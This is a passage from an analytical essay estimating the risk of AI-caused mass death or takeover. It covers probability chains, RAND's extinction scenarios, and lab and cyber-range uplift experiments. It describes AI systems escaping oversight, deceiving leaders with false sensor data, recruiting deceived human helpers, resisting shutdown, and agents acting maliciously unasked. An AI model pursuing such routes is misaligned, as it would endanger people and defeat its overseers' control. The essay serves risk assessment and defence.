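> 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.078, or about 8%

A person can consistently think that every step is more likely than not and that the outcome is unlikely. But the calculation works only if every condition is necessary, and Winfield's condition that the AI fully understands how it works isn't. AI companies already use their models to speed up research, although neither the models nor the staff fully understand how the models work. Removing that condition raises the result to 13%.

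The most careful calculation of this kind is by Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy. He gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
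| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly everyone has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

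His table shows how much each disagreement matters. If the first premise were certain, his original estimate would rise only from 5% to 8%. If the third and fifth premises each had an 80% chance instead of 40%, it would rise to about 21%. On these figures, whether developers can control AGI and whether people can recover from a failure matter more than when AGI arrives, which is the subject of most public argument. Earlier arrival could also raise the probability of the third premise, because developers would have less time to learn how to control such systems.

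Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth premise covers every step from a trillion-dollar disaster to the permanent defeat of humanity. He explains it by the difference in scale and the possibility that people will respond in time, not by any particular weapon. The other premises can be broken down further. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument as narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test that claim today, but they can't test the fifth premise by experiment, so anyone defending or attacking the 40% has to study possible routes to harm.

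Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the misuse of estimates that multiply together the probabilities of several stages. His favourite example is Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won. In a passage that jefftk quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes. The first is that people don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they imagine that the earlier ones have happened. Trump's survival of the first few stages, for example, should have made the later ones look much easier. People also forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome, and they avoid giving very high or very low probabilities.

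The third mistake can make almost anything look improbable. Suppose a sceptic splits each of five conditions, all given a 60% probability, into three smaller ones. Each of the fifteen would then need a probability of about 84% to leave the overall estimate unchanged. If a reader gives each one 80% because that feels more natural, the overall estimate falls from 8% to 3.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

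jefftk, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, replies that businesses use the same method to predict how many visitors to a website will become customers, and that it works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can correct each step using data from thousands of visitors. Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by restating his argument with three premises, which also gave about 5%. This is only a weak check, because he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent.

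A more recent estimate shows how much a chain can leave out. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and used five stages to reach a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. He put the chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI at 8%, but the chain didn't include misuse. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticises the estimate and shows that careless use of stages can also produce alarming numbers. Someone who knows nothing about the risk in 2093 might give humanity a "reasonable" 99% chance of surviving that year. Doing the same for every year in a century gives a 63% chance of doom.

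### Many possible routes

Proponents often say that the danger doesn't depend on any one route because there are many. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is:

> 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183, or about 18%

A proponent can therefore admit that each route to harm is very unlikely and still be worried. But this method is as easy to abuse as the sceptic's. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if people slightly overestimate each route, a long enough list will make anything look likely. Fifty routes at 2% each give a combined chance of 64%. If someone assigned 2% only because they couldn't rule a route out, and the true figure is 0.1%, the combined chance is about 5%.

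Both calculations also assume independence, which is rare in real accidents. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire. It burned more than 1,600 cables and disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems, so operators had to improvise to keep the core cool. Engineers had treated the cooling systems as separate safeguards, but their cables ran through the same place.

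The same thing can happen in a chain of conditions about AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is very hard to control. Each of five conditions has a 90% chance of holding if it is, and a 30% chance if AI is easy to control. Every condition still has a 60% chance overall, but all five now hold about 30% of the time. Each condition that holds makes it more likely that AI is hard to control, which raises the chance that the next one holds. The first has a 60% chance, the second has a 75% chance if the first holds, and the fifth has an 89% chance if the first four hold.

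Dependence between routes usually lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose all ten routes require an AI system to escape its makers' oversight, which has a 10% chance of happening, and each route then has an independent 20% chance of success. Each route is 2% likely overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9%, compared with about 18% if the routes were fully independent.

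| | Independent | Sharing a cause, as above | All happen or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five necessary conditions, 60% each | 8% | 30% | 60% |
| Ten alternative routes, 2% each | 18% | 9% | 2% |

A proponent who tells sceptics that their steps are linked should therefore check whether the proponent's own routes are linked too. Links between steps could also bring the answer below 8%, for example if an early disaster frightened governments into strict controls that made the later steps in a chain less likely.

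In the example with shared oversight, closing off one of the ten routes would reduce the risk only from 8.9% to 8.7%, but halving the chance of escape would halve the risk. Jackson and colleagues discuss using Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others, to include such links. The networks need many probabilities that experts find hard to estimate. AI also poses a problem that nuclear reactors don't, because nobody can list everything a general-purpose system might do, while an engineer can list most of the ways a reactor might fail. Any list of routes to harm, or of ways people might stop them, will therefore be incomplete.

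### Why a detailed story convinces people

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. The invasion gave people a reason to imagine the suspension, so the less probable story seemed more plausible.

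Stories about AI can mislead people in the same way. Suppose AI catastrophe has a 5% chance, and a writer describes one with four particular details, each with an independent 50% chance of being right if a catastrophe happens. The whole story then has about a 0.3% chance of being right. Winfield made a related complaint in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014). He asked readers to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel and to picture the nightmares that might follow. They would soon want to ban the research, though nobody had given them a reason to expect the invention. The comparison is weaker now than it was in 2014, because several companies are trying to build superintelligence and can point to measured progress.

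A story can still be useful evidence to someone who thought no route existed. It should raise their estimate if its steps hold up when checked, but not just because it is vivid. A sceptic who finds a mistake in the 0.3% story has little reason to lower the 5%, unless the mistake concerns a barrier that every other route also faces.

Extra premises lower a conclusion's probability if they are further events that must happen, but raise it if they are additional reasons to expect the same event. Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions on the podcast had slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 on average compared with 5.47, but that difference alone doesn't make the pessimistic arguments weaker.

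### How much detail each claim needs

The more specific and confident a claim is, the more of the route its supporter should provide. Someone who says that AI will probably kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 needs to give a full route that covers what the AI or its users would do, what equipment and help they would need, how long it would take and why nobody would stop them in time. The near date makes this more reasonable to ask, because an attack before 2030 would have to use laboratories, factories and weapons that already exist or that someone could build within a few years. Bill Gates's claim that AI could already cause a billion deaths also needs a full route.

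Someone who says there is a 5% chance of catastrophe needs to show only that each barrier to it is passable. A security consultant can warn a bank that burglars might get in without predicting which night they will come or which window they will use. She does have to show that someone could open the lock, silence the alarm and get past the guard, and that doing one wouldn't make the others impossible. For AI, the barriers include the difficulty of getting materials, producing something deadly in large quantities, spreading it and overcoming people's attempts to protect themselves. If one of these barriers looks impassable by every known route, 5% is too high unless there is good reason to expect an unknown route.

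A warning doesn't need to name a concrete route to harm if it already assumes that AI systems have what they need to cause it. If AI systems were far better than people at everything, had plenty of time and resources, and wanted control of the world, people would probably lose, and the chess analogy is enough to make that plausible. But this claim includes no date or number of deaths, so it can't support a forecast that has both. Christiano's figure of 10% for a takeover within a year needs evidence that AI systems could get past each barrier to taking control in that time. A forecast of mass death would need further evidence.

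Sceptics should meet the same standard. One barrier is enough to show that a proposed route fails, but showing that AI can't cause a catastrophe at all requires a barrier that blocks every route. Hans Bethe's calculation found such a barrier to an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere. Vermeer and his colleagues found serious obstacles to extinction on the three routes they studied but couldn't rule it out. Their findings support a low probability of extinction by those routes but don't establish how likely any of them is to kill one person in ten.

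## Could AI cause mass death through pathogens, nuclear weapons or the climate?

Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon began as sceptics, expecting people to be too adaptable, too numerous and too scattered for AI to wipe them out. Their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They took three threats that many people already regard as existential and worked out what an AI system would have to do to cause extinction with each, counting only the death of every human as extinction.

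RAND's study analysed scenarios on paper, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it wargaming. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens. They called the climate scenario "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they couldn't say how AI would bring it about. Sceptics who cite the report as reassurance are therefore relying only on the nuclear finding.

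### A scattered species

Marcus also argues in his 2023 essay *p(doom)* that people are hard to wipe out because they live almost everywhere. He estimates that Covid killed about one person in a thousand, and he doubts that even a nuclear war would kill everyone. The 1918 influenza shows how much isolation can help. The governor of American Samoa closed its ports and nobody there died of the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

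Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce the population below 5,000, the threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in every 1.6 million.

Marcus himself gives the main reply, which is that a catastrophe is much easier to cause than extinction. He means an event that kills 1% or more of humanity, but the point holds at 10% too. India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people, so a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching any remote islands. He also admits that his failure to think of a convincing extinction scenario isn't strong evidence, because people have often failed to imagine technologies that later arrived.

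The argument from dispersal should lower a reader's estimate of extinction but barely change their estimate of catastrophe. If a reader gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance and thinks half of such catastrophes would kill everyone, they give extinction a 2.5% chance. If the argument lowers that share to a tenth, their estimate of extinction falls to 0.5% and their estimate of catastrophe stays at 5%. Both groups of forecasters in the tournament had already allowed for this, since they rated extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

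### Pathogens

RAND's team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. They judged that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI system would have to find and kill those people by other means, and the team couldn't determine how likely that was.

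Other specialists are more doubtful. In Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, the infectious disease doctor Amesh Adalja says a pandemic alone probably wouldn't wipe out humanity, because the immune system is a broad and effective defence. In his research review *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) writes that he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do so. He also cites two estimates of the chance of extinction from engineered diseases, both based on little data. One is "extremely low", and the other, by the philosopher Toby Ord, is 1 in 30 over the coming century.

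A pandemic could plausibly kill a tenth of humanity. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. A disease that infected half of all people would reach 10% if it killed one in five of them. The Black Death and the epidemics that followed Columbus were deadlier than that in the places they struck. People today have vaccines and understand what causes infectious disease, but air travel could spread an outbreak faster. A bad enough pandemic could cause further deaths by keeping the people who supply food, water and power away from work.

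Biological disasters worse than any in history may be possible. In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to research towards "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms that would be built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has made these bacteria, but the scientists warned that they might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants.

The difficulty of the practical work is the best reason to doubt that a catastrophic biological attack is near. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill everyone but its own members, had plenty of money and trained scientists. Its attempts to use anthrax failed, and its nerve gas attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed about 20 people. The Soviet Union got much further with biological weapons, but its programme employed tens of thousands of people. Neither had an AI that could give expert advice at any hour, so it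 will take experiments to find out whether AI makes this work much easier.

### Nuclear weapons

Vermeer's team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI system could launch all of the world's nuclear warheads. There aren't enough warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the world's usable farmland. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause a "nuclear winter", but even explosions over the places with the most to burn would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs did.

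The same war could easily kill a tenth of humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study in which Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan would kill more than 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion, mostly through famine. Even if the second estimate were six times too high, the toll would still be about a tenth of the world's people. The first estimate has much less room for error, and Reisner and colleagues expect far less soot to form and spread.

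They disagree partly about whether smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air for years. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells didn't rise that high, while smoke from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, but neither fire was much like a burning city.

Nuclear weapons already exist, so the barrier is whatever stops people from using them. RAND's team considered three ways AI might get past it. A government could give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI system could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it could gain control of nuclear systems without permission. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which addresses the first of these but not deception. False data would have to be consistent across sensors to work, since other sensors exposed the false alarms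 of 1979 and 1980.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, notes in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the RAND report treats both deception and unauthorised control as serious risks. The report sets them aside only because one nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. That reason is fair in a study of extinction, but it doesn't address the risk of a billion deaths.

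Marcus describes how AI could contribute to a nuclear war without having access to any nuclear system. Criminals bet on a fall in share prices and use AI to shut down America's power grid and internet. The US government blames Russia, and the conflict escalates. The scenario doesn't require anyone to want a nuclear war or AI to be superintelligent, so it could happen within five years even if AGI doesn't arrive. But leaders have had reasons to misread one another since 1945, and an estimate of AI catastrophe should include only the risk that AI adds. If AI raises the chance of a nuclear war from 1% to 1.5% a year, it adds about 2.5 percentage points over five years. The added risk of catastrophe is smaller, because not every nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity.

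### The climate

Ordinary global warming wouldn't cause human extinction even if AI sped it up, according to Vermeer's Scientific American article, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

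Vermeer points out that the gas needed for RAND's scenario would weigh less than the plastic the world produces in a year. The comparison makes the task sound easier than it is, because plastic production took about 70 years to grow from 2 million tonnes a year to more than 400 million, and customers paid for it. Factories on that scale would be hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported that annual emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. RAND's scenario needs more than 10,000 times as much gas as that increase. Still, the scientists took several years to notice the CFCs, and stored gas wouldn't show up in air samples until somebody released it.

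Carbon dioxide would act even more slowly. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions a model in which a type of cloud that cools the planet breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches around 1,300 parts per million, adding 8°C of warming. The concentration is now about a third of that, and at its present rate of increase it would take nearly three centuries to reach that level. Even the more powerful greenhouse gases would take decades to have their full effect, because the oceans warm slowly. So although the climate route is the best answer to RAND's hypothesis about extinction, it is the least relevant to a catastrophe within five years.

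### What an AI system would need

The report lists four things and concludes that an AI system would need all four to cause human extinction by any of these routes. Most of them matter less if the outcome is the death of one person in ten rather than extinction.

| Needed for extinction | Needed to kill a tenth of humanity? |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | No. A reckless user, or a war that nobody planned, could be enough |
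| Control of key physical systems | Usually, though people can supply it, and a deceived leader can order a launch |
| The ability to persuade people or hide from them | Usually, but for much less time |
| The ability to keep going without people | No. More than 7 billion people would still be alive |

Vermeer says that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. His claim doesn't apply to catastrophes short of extinction, because accidents and misjudgements have already brought countries close to nuclear war, as the table shows.

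Today's AI systems lack many of the abilities they would need to cause mass death deliberately. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that they aren't capable of making people lose control of them. To do that, they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes that some AI agents have already acted maliciously without being told to, so these abilities may not be far off.

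### Barriers that every route shares

Each route faces different obstacles. Governments have built nuclear weapons and mounted them on missiles, but guard them closely. Potent warming gases would spread around the world on their own, but somebody would first have to build an enormous industry to produce them. Pathogens need neither missiles nor an industry of that size, but they require scarce materials and skilled laboratory work, and people can respond by isolating themselves and developing vaccines.

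Having more time usually helps the defenders. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a rogue AI would have to overcome many physical constraints and that people would have several "natural checkpoints" at which to reduce the danger. This argument is most convincing for the climate route, where people would have years to notice the factories, and least convincing for a nuclear crisis, when a president may have only minutes. For biological threats, the number of checkpoints depends on what governments have funded and prepared. After running exercises about an AI-aided biological threat, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) proposed better disease surveillance, early warning and intelligence work in *Infinite Potential*.

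AI could also weaken several barriers at once, and modest effects on each could combine into a large increase in risk. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. AI may make attackers more capable, make complicated systems easier to break and leave people less time to respond. If it raised each factor by 50%, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). Nobody has measured the three factors, and defenders have AI too, so this example is only illustrative.

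An AI system also depends on the people it might kill. RAND's team wrote that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that AI relies on "would almost certainly shut down". Power stations need fuel and staff, and computer hardware breaks often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults interrupted the work about once every three hours. Advanced replacement chips come from a few factories, most of them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

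AI's dependence on people to keep it running is a strong barrier against extinction, though a system that needed only a few copies of itself could run for a while on a handful of servers and some solar panels. The barrier is weaker against catastrophe. A careful AI system would have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them, but a careless one might cause a disaster that also destroyed its own power supply, and a terrorist using AI wouldn't care whether the system still worked after the attack.

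### Help from people

RAND's team says that an AI system would need human help or generally capable robots to carry out a biological attack. The Existential Risk Observatory replies that robots are unnecessary, because an AI system could persuade people to help, or hire them with money stolen from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges.

People often do work without knowing what it is for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most didn't know they were producing uranium for a bomb. A Malaysian company made centrifuge parts for the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, and said it thought they were for the oil and gas industry. Khan's network operated for many years before Western intelligence agencies broke it up in 2003 and 2004. Deceived helpers can therefore supply an AI with materials, equipment and labour, which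 are most of what software lacks.

But each additional helper makes it more likely that someone will report the plan. If ten people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 100 people, it is 63%. Deception avoids some of this risk, since suppliers can't report a plan they don't know about. But somebody has to put the pieces together, and that work is the hardest to disguise. Anyone skilled enough to do it is likely to wonder what it is for, and most people would stop if they realised they were helping to kill millions.

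**Willing helpers** remove that problem. Few people share Aum Shinrikyo's aims, but those who do already have a motive, so the AI system doesn't have to turn against anyone. It only has to answer questions that its makers meant it to refuse. These people would still have to obtain materials and manufacture a weapon. Governments are another kind of willing helper, since many want AI in their armed forces and can provide money, weapons and legal permission.

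Using people makes it easier for an AI system to cause a catastrophe, but helps it much less in causing extinction. The people it hired would fall ill or run away like everyone else, so it would lose their help when it needed to find the last survivors.

### New technology and robots

The Observatory's other complaint is that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would limit itself to known threats. ÓhÉigeartaigh also thinks technologies nobody has developed yet may be the greatest direct risk of extinction.

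Nanotechnology is the usual example. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that worked out how proteins fold and then used made-to-order proteins to build working nanomachines. Since 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has made it routine to predict the shapes of most proteins, but nobody has built such machines. This suggests that protein folding wasn't the only obstacle, but it is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a machine and AlphaFold isn't a superintelligence. Living cells already do many of the things that nanomachines would do, and they need energy and raw materials. A machine that had to survive outdoors would face similar limits, and its designers would probably need many rounds of experiments.

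A superintelligence might finish those experiments faster than people expect. But predicting deaths by 2030 through this route requires assuming both that superintelligence arrives and that it can develop, produce and spread an unknown technology in the time left. That is possible, but much less likely than the arrival of superintelligence alone.

Robots are a better-understood way for an AI system to stop depending on people. The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, most of which do a single job in one place. Suppose an AI system needed 100 million general-purpose robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and started with 100,000. The number would have to double ten times. American production of military aircraft grew from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years, with the full support of the government and millions of workers.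 At that pace, reaching 100 million robots would take ten years, or a little over three if the number doubled every four months.

Robots that helped to build more robots might reach the faster pace, but no industry of comparable size has grown that quickly. People might also build them willingly. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese leaders let AI build up a robot industry because each side fears falling behind, and the AI kills people in 2030, once it no longer needs them. The leaders' support means that humans don't block the build-up, but the scenario depends on superintelligence arriving almost on schedule and on very fast construction afterwards.

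### Losing control without mass killing

Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Observatory gives the example of Rotterdam, where German bombs killed about 1,150 people in May 1940 and the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory concludes that an AI system could take control with far less violence than RAND considered, and could then bring about extinction by any means and at any speed.

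The ratio is misleading, because German troops had already overrun much of the country and the Dutch surrendered to them as well as to the bombers. An AI system would need something in place of those troops, such as soldiers, police or robots that obeyed it. But the occupation supports the Observatory's larger point. The Germans went on to murder about 100,000 Dutch Jews, using local population registers and officials who stayed in their jobs. A regime that already controls a country can kill on a scale it could not have managed from outside.

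Control could also pass to AI gradually. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) expects AI to surpass people across the board in about five years, and thinks they could then lose power either quickly to a rogue system or little by little. In the second case, people would hand over one decision after another because AI made better decisions, without AI having to defeat them.

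RAND did not study takeover, so its findings are little help in estimating the chance of one. The Observatory also notes, in a reply to a reader, that an AI system in control would be in no hurry and could have billions of years to carry out its plans. If so, the deaths might come long after 2031 or not at all, and a system that still needed people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep most of them alive. A reader who accepts Christiano's 10% for a takeover within a year, and thinks a third of such takeovers would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years, would put the chance of near-term catastrophe by this route at about 3%.

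## What have experiments and real incidents shown so far?

Researchers cannot test a whole route to mass death, but they can test single steps with harmless materials. In February 2026, they published the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Much more evidence about hacking emerged over the rest of the year, some from tests and some from attacks that nobody had planned.

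### Beginners in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to use the internet and the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

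The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

On individual tasks, AI seemed to help a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have more than doubled a beginner's chances or reduced them by about a quarter. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. But the chatbots often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

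Only nine people finished the core tasks, which limits what the main result can show. If AI made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either group. If AI doubled a beginner's chance of finishing, we would expect about two-thirds of the finishers to have had it. Four of the nine did, and we can calculate how probable that split would be for effects of different sizes.

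| AI multiplies the chance of finishing by | Chance that exactly 4 of 9 finishers had AI | Evidence for "no effect" over this |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 25% | – |
| 2 | 10% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 4% | 6 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 460 to 1 |

A reader who initially thought no effect and a doubling of the odds equally likely should now assign about 71% probability to no effect, which is a modest shift. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. A tenfold effect is very unlikely, at least for the people and models in this trial.

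The trial was too small because fewer people succeeded than expected. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. Forecasters had underestimated AI on mathematics benchmarks but overestimated it here, which is a good reason not to infer laboratory skill from test scores.

The result is weak evidence about newer models, since participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial and developers have released several generations since. It is also weak evidence about people with some university training in biology, such as Aum Shinrikyo's scientists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such users may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can spot bad answers.

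The trial left out some barriers that a real attacker would face. The participants had a stocked laboratory and did the tasks separately, so they never had to obtain materials or complete a whole project. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells on their own. Hong and colleagues had expected that to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor. Sceptics who rely on hands-on skill as a barrier should therefore check which skills are actually hard to learn.

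### Planning is easier to help with

AI helps beginners much more with tasks done on a computer. The same review describes a 2026 study of eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents working without human help. Every agent beat the median expert on all three kinds of task, which included designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots. In three experiments, a real robot followed an OpenAI model's instructions and assembled the intended DNA.

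Robots could eventually make a beginner's lack of manual skill matter less. But these experiments covered only one harmless step, and someone still had to own the robot and keep it supplied.

Suppose a project has two computer steps and three laboratory steps, and a person has an independent 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 0.03%. If AI raises the chance to 80% for each computer step but doesn't help with the laboratory steps, the chance of completing all five rises to about 0.5%. That is 16 times as high, but the project still almost always fails. Someone worried about AI could cite the sixteenfold increase and a sceptic could cite the 0.5%, using the same evidence. How much to worry would then depend on how many people tried.

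### How a developer judges the risk

AI companies use results like these to decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test run by Reflection, which makes Beam. Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and Reflection scored the plans on 14 points that a workable protocol should cover. Nobody did any laboratory work. The sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the difference between the two groups' scores wasn't statistically significant.

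Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion. It compared Beam with another AI model, which doesn't measure how much either one helps compared with having no AI. The trial may also have failed to show a difference between the two models because its sample was too small. The comparison is relevant to a narrower question, whether releasing Beam adds to the danger from models that people can already get, but it is weak evidence even on that. Reflection says it used the trial as only one input. It has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

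OpenAI took the opposite approach to the same uncertainty in 2025. When it first treated a model as "high" risk in biology, it said it was acting as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. The two companies' conclusions therefore differ partly because they make different assumptions when the evidence is poor, and neither conclusion measures how likely an attack is.

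The biological evidence gives the route claim some support on planning but very little on laboratory work by beginners. The most useful evidence would come from a laboratory trial of late-2026 models with people who know some biology, but no such trial has been published.

### Simulated break-ins

The evidence on hacking is more recent and much less reassuring. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and lets AI models attack them. Its tests became much harder during 2026.

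| Simulated network | What the model had to do | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Take over a small, weakly defended company network in 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 with a later version |
| Cooling Tower | Attack a network that includes industrial equipment | The later version of Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Take control of a well-secured company's research network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

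AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

AISI built Zero Energy to answer part of that objection. Unlike the earlier networks, it had strong security controls and no weakness planted for the models to find. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on its first attempt. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 15.4 hours and its median cost was $168. The older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded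 in every run it completed, but typically took nearly 43 hours and cost $429. Both models carried out their own security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building tools.

A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 attempts only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably higher than 78%. This inference doesn't extend to other networks, because all 12 attempts were on the same one.

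The test may also have been too easy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automatic protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. One of the usual Windows defences was off, some recent security updates were missing, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

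Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or get past a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a bigger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve their results. But 12 out of 12 is not a minimum success rate for attacks on real companies, which have staff who might notice an attack.

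The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, ran a harder test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but the newer model still failed most of the challenges.

These tests support the route claim for one kind of step, breaking into computers. They don't show that a model would do it unasked, because the testers told it to.

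### The attack on Hugging Face

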